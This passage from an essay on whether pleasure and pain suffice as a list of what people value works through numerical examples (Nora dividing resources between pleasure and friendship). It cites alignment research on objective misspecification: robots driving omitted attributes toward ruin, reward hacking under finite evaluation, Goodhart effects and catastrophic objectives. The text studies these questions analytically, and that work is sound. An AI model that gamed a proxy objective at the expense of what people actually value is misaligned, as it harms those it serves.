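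The pinch is less convincing as evidence about all pains. People may recognize a pinch by one feeling and grief by another, and call both painful because they want both to stop. Nelson argues that a shared feeling explains our knowledge of our own pains better than theories of this kind do. If he is right, Nora's list needs only two entries. If not, "pleasure" may name whatever experiences she likes, and a description of what she likes could be as varied as Frankena's catalogue of goods.

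Some hedonists deliberately make their list more varied. Nelson reads Mill as holding that intellectual pleasures are worth more than bodily ones even when they are no more pleasant. Roger Crisp holds that perhaps no amount of enjoyment from lemonade could equal the enjoyment of reading *Pride and Prejudice*. Ben Bramble thinks that a pleasure adds nothing to a life if it merely repeats an earlier one. If Nora gets 3 units of pleasure from each of ten identical bites of cake, Nelson's formula gives 30, while Bramble would count only the first 3. These views may fit people's judgements better than a plain sum, but each requires knowing more about a pleasure than its size. A hedonist who gave separate weights to the pleasures of friendship, knowledge and beauty would have a list almost as varied as her opponent's, although every entry would be a feeling.

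### How much pleasure makes up for a pain

Even if all pleasures are alike and all pains are alike, a hedonist needs an exchange rate between pleasure and pain. Suppose Nora can choose between a history with 100 units of pleasure and 20 of pain, and one with 40 of pleasure and 5 of pain. If each unit of pain cancels k units of pleasure, the first is worth 100 − 20k and the second 40 − 5k. She should choose the first if k is below 4 and the second if it is above 4.

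We can't find the value of k by measuring pleasure alone or pain alone. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure and distress to heat and cold, which are separate qualities that meet at a neutral point. The water temperature that feels neutral to a hand depends on what the hand is used to, but the neutral feeling is always the same. Mitrouchev doubts that the neutral point of pleasure is so stable, since someone who grows rich enough to buy caviar may enjoy tuna less. Even if it were stable, we still wouldn't know whether a pain of 5 is as bad as a pleasure of 5 is good.

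In Kahneman and colleagues' theory, the value function v contains the exchange rate. Fifty minutes of pain followed by ten minutes of pleasure are good overall only if the pleasure's average value under v is more than five times the size of the pain's. Nelson's account of how to measure pleasures and pains doesn't imply that they share a scale either. He assumes, in his claim about welfare, that the good of pleasure and the bad of pain can be weighed against each other. One could also define a unit of pain as the amount that one unit of pleasure makes up for. Then k would always be 1, but we would have to know Nora's preferences before we could measure her pain.

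A single exchange rate may not be enough. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses someone who would refuse one second of torture in return for eternal bliss. If every day of bliss adds the same amount, enough days will outweigh any finite pain, whatever k is. Her refusal makes sense if she discounts the future. With a δ of 0.99, endless days at level 5 are worth only 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 units, so a second of torture that counted as −600 would outweigh them. Or she may give freedom from extreme pain absolute priority over pleasure, while still accepting a headache for a good party. Both explanations use only pleasure and pain, but they would lead her to different choices in other cases.

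### Whose pleasure counts

An ethical hedonist, unlike a psychological hedonist, has to compare one person's pleasure or pain with another's. For example, she needs to know whether a pain that Nora rates at 6 is worse than one that Paul rates at 5.

Some evidence suggests that people use similar scales. An observer estimated the discomfort of one group of colonoscopy patients every minute, and these estimates correlated at 0.71 with the patients' own later judgements. But a stoical patient might groan less and give lower ratings while feeling as much pain as anyone else. The observer and the patient would then agree, and both would underestimate the pain.

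The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that the value of an outcome for a group must be a sum of individual utilities if two conditions hold. First, each person's preferences among gambles, and the group's ranking of them, must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. Second, the group's ranking must follow any preference or indifference that everyone shares. Schwarz shows how much this rules out. Suppose a coin toss gives Nora 20 units and Paul none, or the reverse. Each can expect 10 units, so both are indifferent between the toss and getting 10 units each, and the group's ranking must treat the two options as equally good. If the two unequal outcomes are equally good, then either one must be as good as both people getting 10 units.

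Someone who thinks equal shares of pleasure are better has to reject one of the conditions of Harsanyi's theorem and add the distribution of pleasure to her list. The theorem also doesn't show how to compare one person's units with another's, because each person's utility function has an arbitrary unit.

### What a perfect instrument would leave open

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a perfect instrument that would record the height of a person's pleasure at every moment. If Nora wore one, it could show which of two cold-water trials hurt more, and correct her memory. It couldn't show how much she discounts next year's pleasure or how much pain she would accept for a given pleasure, because these depend on her preferences, not her feelings. A few well-chosen questions might reveal them. For example, if she is indifferent between 9 units of pleasure today and 10 tomorrow, and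 value is proportional to pleasure, her δ is 0.9.

Armstrong is therefore right that "maximize pleasure minus pain" isn't yet a utility function. But for a psychological hedonist, a discount rate, an exchange rate and the shape of V would supply much of what is missing without adding a new kind of thing to want. A desire for steady pleasure, a satisfying life story or an equal distribution would add a new kind, and no improvement in the instrument could show that Nora ought to have such a desire.

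The harder problem is deciding what the instrument should record. If all pleasures share a feeling, its designer can look for that feeling, though a precise description of it might still be very long. If pleasures have nothing in common except that the person having them likes them, the designer would have to find out what that person likes, one kind of experience at a time.

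## What is lost when the list is too short

Someone who acts for another person may have to choose a list before knowing whether that person is a hedonist. Suppose a guardian is making decisions for Nora while she is unconscious. If his list contains pleasure, pain, friendship and knowledge, and he learns that she wants only pleasure and freedom from pain, he can set the weights on friendship and knowledge to zero and rank histories as she does. But if his list contains only pleasure and pain, and he learns that she also cares about her friends, no choice of weights can account for that, because friendship isn't on the list.

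A long list can therefore represent a hedonist as well as people with other preferences, whom a hedonist's list can't represent. This is a practical reason to start with the longer list when we don't know whether people want anything besides pleasure, but it isn't evidence that they do.

### Moving everything to one good

Suppose Nora cares equally about pleasure and friendship, and both depend on how she divides 32 units of a resource such as free time. If p units go to pleasure and f to friendship, the value is √p + √f, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. With 16 units in each, the value is 4 + 4 = 8. An assistant who thinks only pleasure matters will move all 32 units to it. Pleasure then rises from 4 to about 5.7, friendship falls from 4 to 0, and the total falls from 8 to about 5.7.

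The assistant's mistake wouldn't always do harm straight away. Suppose Nora had started with only 4 units in pleasure:

| Units in pleasure | Units in friendship | Value to Nora |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28 | 7.3 |
| 10 | 22 | 7.9 |
| 16 | 16 | 8.0 |
| 22 | 10 | 7.9 |
| 28 | 4 | 7.3 |
| 32 | 0 | 5.7 |

Up to 16 units, the assistant makes her better off by her own standards. The last four units harm her more than the twelve before them.

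The opposite mistake can lose just as much value. If Nora is a hedonist and the assistant divides the units evenly, she gets 4 instead of 5.7, again 71% of the best possible value. So a long list protects a hedonist only if someone finds out that her other weights are zero.

If a complete lack of friendship would be a disaster for her, the two mistakes are no longer equally bad. Suppose the value is the natural logarithm of p plus the natural logarithm of f. An even split is worth 5.5. If only a thousandth of a unit is left for friendship, the value is −3.4, and it falls without limit as friendship approaches zero. A hedonist, whose value is just the natural logarithm of p, would lose only 0.7 from an even split.

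### Whether one omission could ruin everything

Yudkowsky argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that leaving out a single human value could make the future almost worthless. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time. Another mind wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they are about anything real, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it hasn't helped anyone. A third makes real discoveries but doesn't value conscious experience, so nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky isn't sure this last case is possible.

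He claims that more than one omission would be ruinous, not that every omission would be. He also says that a full defence would draw on about three quarters of his earlier essays, so the cases mainly illustrate his conclusion. A hedonist would see no loss in the second case if the feelings were pleasant enough. The third case, though, counts against any list that leaves out experience, however long.

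The square-root example doesn't support a claim this strong, because Nora keeps 71% of the value when the assistant ignores friendship. She would lose everything if the value were √(p × f), since an even split would then be worth 16 and putting everything into pleasure would be worth 0. Boredom may work like this, since someone who values variety may think the millionth replay of an experience adds nothing. So whether omitting one property would be ruinous depends on both its weight and how it combines with the others.

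### A theorem about omitted attributes

An omission can also be ruinous when values simply add up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, consider a person who cares about several attributes of the world and a robot whose instructions mention only some of them. They prove that the robot will eventually make the person worse off than any level one cares to name, under these conditions:

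- The person always prefers more of each attribute, and so do the robot's instructions for the attributes they mention.
- All the attributes use up shared resources, so there is a limit to how far they can rise together.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than any given level. This holds, for example, if values and resource costs both add up, each attribute has at least some minimum cost per unit, and the value gained per unit of resources keeps falling towards zero as the attribute increases.
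- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough.

The proof begins with all possible states that are at least as good for the person as the chosen level. One of these states scores highest by the robot's instructions. But the robot can raise the score further by taking a little more from an attribute omitted from the instructions and using the resources for one that is included. The states that score highest overall must therefore be worse for the person than the chosen level.

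Each condition matters. In the square-root example, the loss stops at 5.7 because friendship can't fall below zero. If the value were p + f, with no diminishing returns, moving everything to pleasure would leave Nora no worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways an incomplete list can be safe. In the first, the robot keeps every omitted attribute as it is, so any improvement on the listed ones is a real improvement. This is hard to arrange when nobody knows what has been left out. In the second, the list can consist of whatever the person cares about most at the margin, and the robot takes small steps without wasting resources. When Nora has 4 units in pleasure and 28 in friendship, another unit is worth about 0.25 in pleasure and 0.09 in friendship, so pursuing pleasure helps her. She has to change the instructions when those two values become equal.

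Combining these methods can lead to the best possible state. In each round, the robot trades only between the attribute that matters most at the margin and the one that matters least, and keeps everything else fixed. The robot needs only two attributes at a time, but someone who knows the whole list must choose them each round.

### Results that extend or limit the theorem

The assistant in the example ignores friendship completely. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026), which builds on work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, shows that an agent that cares partly about its evaluation and partly about what the person really wants still tends to put too little effort into whatever the evaluation leaves out. Suppose the assistant gives pleasure a weight of 1 and friendship a weight of ½. It will put 25.6 units into pleasure and 6.4 into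 friendship, for a value of 7.6. Nora still loses something, but far less than when the assistant ignored friendship.

Effort spent on a measured quality can also improve an unmeasured one. Wang and Huang point out that this reduces the neglect of unmeasured qualities but doesn't remove it unless the two are perfectly connected. Friendship is a major source of pleasure, so an assistant that wanted only Nora's pleasure would normally arrange for her to see Paul. It would stop if it found an easier way to make her feel just as good.

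*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) considers choosing among ready-made options, where each option's score is its true value plus an error. Suppose the true value and the error are independent and follow bell curves with variances of 4 and 1. Among options that score above a very high cut-off, the average true value is then about four fifths of the cut-off. Choosing higher scores keeps producing better options, although the score eventually becomes almost useless for telling which of the remaining options is best.

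The result is very different if huge errors are much more common than huge true values, and tend to occur where the true value is low. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of this kind, the average true value falls towards its minimum as the cut-off rises. If Nora cares mostly about her friend's survival, the illusion pill is an error of this kind for a guardian who scores options by pleasure alone. The harm the guardian does depends on how many such options there are and how hard he searches for high scores.

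In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a fixed objective must contain to be safe for a very capable AI system to pursue. Their lower bound depends on how much information it takes to identify a safe outcome, and on how many safe outcomes the objective must identify in case some are unattainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the objective must identify about a million. They conclude that the information required would usually be far more than anyone could provide.

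However, the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another, which the paper acknowledges as a limitation. The paper also proves a version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value, but the values of different groups are still unrelated. A property list relates the values of different outcomes, because in an additive utility function a few weights determine the values of many combinations of properties. The theorem is therefore less worrying for someone whose preferences fit such a list, although recognising friendship or fairness in a world history may take a lot of information.

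Marklund and colleagues also show that, however little information an objective may contain, some objective within that limit does better than the best uninformed policy if the agent pursues it only weakly. This requires that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. A crude list can therefore be useful if the agent pursues it weakly, even when pursuing it strongly would be dangerous.

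### Why both descriptions recommend better health

Suppose a treatment improves Nora's health and raises her energy from 32 units to 50, giving her more for both friendship and pleasure. If she splits her energy evenly between them, her value rises from 8 to 10. If she spends it all on pleasure, her pleasure rises from 5.7 to 7.1. A hedonist and a defender of the long list will both recommend the treatment, and will disagree only about how she should use the extra energy.

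Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares hedonism with the view that people are well off when they get what they want. Both views favour health because it is useful for almost everything. But they will probably stop agreeing once people have most of the generally useful goods and technology lets them pursue very specific kinds of life. A life designed for as much pleasure as possible might become a uniform state of bliss with few meaningful preferences. Such a life might even get worse by the second view's standards as it became more pleasant.

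This is a prediction about technology that doesn't exist yet, but the two-pill case has the same structure. Ordinary medicine usually spares Nora grief by saving her friend, while the illusion pill spares her grief without saving the friend. The agreement between the long and short lists about most of everyday life is therefore weak evidence that the short list is correct.

### What a longer list costs

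Someone has to estimate a weight for each extra entry. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) studies how accurately the weights can be estimated from n choices between pairs of options, when people sometimes choose the option they value less. With d entries, the smallest achievable error is proportional to d/n, so a list twice as long needs twice as many choices for the same accuracy. If only k of the weights differ from zero, and nobody knows which, the error is proportional to k log(d/k)/n.

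Suppose we start with 126 entries, the number reported in the survey of Americans' trade-offs, but the person is a hedonist and only two matter. We would need roughly four times as many choices as if we had known which two to measure, since 2 × ln(126/2) is about 8. If all 126 mattered, we would need about sixty times as many. These comparisons ignore constant factors, but they suggest that starting with a long list requires relatively few extra choices when only a few entries matter. A common method penalises large weights, pushing many of them to zero, and Yao and colleagues show that it does nearly as well as possible if the data are varied enough.

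More data may not help if two properties always occur together. Suppose every visit to Paul gives Nora one unit of pleasure and one of friendship. Weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 0 and 2 all make a visit worth 2, so they all predict the same choices. Yao and colleagues measure error only on the kinds of options people have compared. A list could predict Nora's choices about visits perfectly and still be wrong about the pills, which separate her pleasure from her friend's survival. Adding overlapping properties makes this problem worse and can lead to double counting.

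A long list can also fit mistakes. Suppose Nora answers ten questions and ticks the wrong box on two. If none of the ten comparisons is a combination of the others, ten freely chosen weights can reproduce any set of answers, including the two mistakes, yet the list might predict her next answer badly. A list with two weights couldn't fit most patterns of ten answers, so a good fit would be better evidence for it.

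### When rough weights are enough

Precise weights often matter less than one might expect. Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that simple sums can predict well even when their weights are suboptimal or all equal. But McClelland (1978), in *Equal versus Differential Weighting for Multiattribute Decisions*, showed that how well they predict depends on how the properties vary across the options.

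His formula also applies to a list that leaves something out. Suppose Nora gives pleasure and friendship equal weight, the two vary equally across the options, and their correlation is r. Then the correlation between scores based on pleasure alone and her true scores is √((1 + r)/2).

| Correlation between pleasure and friendship | Correlation between pleasure-only scores and true scores |
|---|---|
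| 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0 | 0.71 |
| −0.75 | 0.35 |
| −0.93 | 0.19 |

The short list works well when pleasant options are usually good for friendship too, but this is rarely true of difficult choices. Once Nora has discarded every option that is worse in both respects than another, she can get more of one good only by giving up some of the other. McClelland estimates that in typical problems with two attributes, the attributes have a correlation of −0.7 to −1 among the remaining options. When Denver's police department was choosing ammunition, for example, the correlation between a bullet's stopping power and its tendency not to cause severe injury was −0.98.

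By the same calculation, a short list can be better than a badly weighted long one. If two properties have a correlation of −0.93 and the more important one should get more than 58% of the weight, using it alone gives scores closer to the true ones than weighting both equally. So a guardian who adds friendship to Nora's list shouldn't assume that any weight is better than none.

Kusumastuti and John (2024), in *Consequences of Missing Objectives in Applications of Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, removed objectives from real decision analyses in fields such as energy planning, conservation and disaster management. The harm varied greatly, depending mainly on the correlations between attributes, how closely matched and spread out the options were, and how unequal the weights were. They also cite research in which people trying to list their objectives produced fewer than half of those they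 later recognised as important. A list written from memory is therefore more likely to be too short than its author realises.

### A long list can still favour a simple future

Even when the list is complete, one entry may have nearly all the influence. In *Complexity of Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*, Wei Dai imagines an alien who has all the values of a typical human being, plus a stronger desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium", matter arranged to produce pleasure. While this is impossible, the alien lives much like anyone else. If he gave all his values to a superintelligent AI, it would fill the universe with orgasmium, even though his list is longer than a human's.

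Dai suspects that something similar may be true of people, because many of their desires are easy to satisfy with enough resources. Suppose friendship adds 10 to Nora's value once it receives 16 units of resources, and further units add nothing, while pleasure adds the square root of the number of units it receives. With 116 units, the best total is 10 + 10 = 20, and ignoring friendship reduces it to about 10.8. With 1,000,016 units, the best total is 1,010, and ignoring friendship reduces it by only about 1%.

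In this case, greater resources make the omission less important, whereas Forethought expects different views to diverge more as power grows. Both can be right, because the best histories according to the two lists may look very different even when the loss by Nora's own standards is small. That loss stays relatively small only if the omitted value stops growing as resources increase and the total value is the sum of the separate values. If pleasure is worth little to her without friends, friendship has to stay on the list however many resources there are, as Dai recognises. Dai also doesn't claim to know which human desires keep growing, and those that do may not be desires for pleasure.

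### How accurate the weights have to be

Stuart Armstrong has suggested that many different compromises between values would be adequate. For example, a person's preferences could get anywhere from 5% to 95% of the weight, with the rest going to her enjoyment. He thinks all of the results would be acceptable, though they could differ enormously. If preferences got no weight, people might be happy while nothing else they wanted counted, and if enjoyment got none, they might get everything they chose and still be miserable, as some people with depression are.

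One objection is that 5% may be too close to zero to prevent a disaster, and Armstrong admits that his argument is informal. The example of pleasure and friendship shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the two really deserve equal weight, but an assistant gives friendship a smaller share and then divides the 32 units as well as possible by that standard:

| Share of weight on friendship | True value (square roots) | True value (logarithms) |
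|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.7 | falls without limit |
| 5% | 5.9 | 3.9 |
| 20% | 6.9 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 8.0 | 5.5 |

A 5% share for friendship is hardly better than leaving it out if the assistant uses square roots, but with logarithms it prevents a disaster, because the assistant will never let friendship get close to zero. So including the right entries can matter more than weighting them accurately, but mainly when running out of something would be terrible. The 5% also has no meaning until someone chooses a scale for comparing a unit of enjoyment with a unit of preference.

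### When to use the short list

A list of pleasure and pain is a reasonable approximation when the things it omits usually rise and fall with pleasure, or stay the same whatever happens. It is good enough for the nurse who decides when Nora may visit Paul, and if the nurse gets it wrong, Paul can complain and the nurse can change the schedule. The short list also makes sense when we have little evidence about someone's other desires, and a poor guess at how much those desires weigh could do more harm than leaving them out.

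A list of only pleasure and pain approximates a person's preferences poorly when an option offers pleasure at the expense of something else the person may want, particularly if the choice is permanent or someone has searched hard for the most pleasant option. The illusion pill and the experience machine are examples. A guardian needn't measure every weight, because he can first check whether any plausible weight would change the decision. In the earlier example, the cure pill is better if Nora values her friend's survival more than 6 units of her own pleasure, so the guardian only needs to know whether she does.
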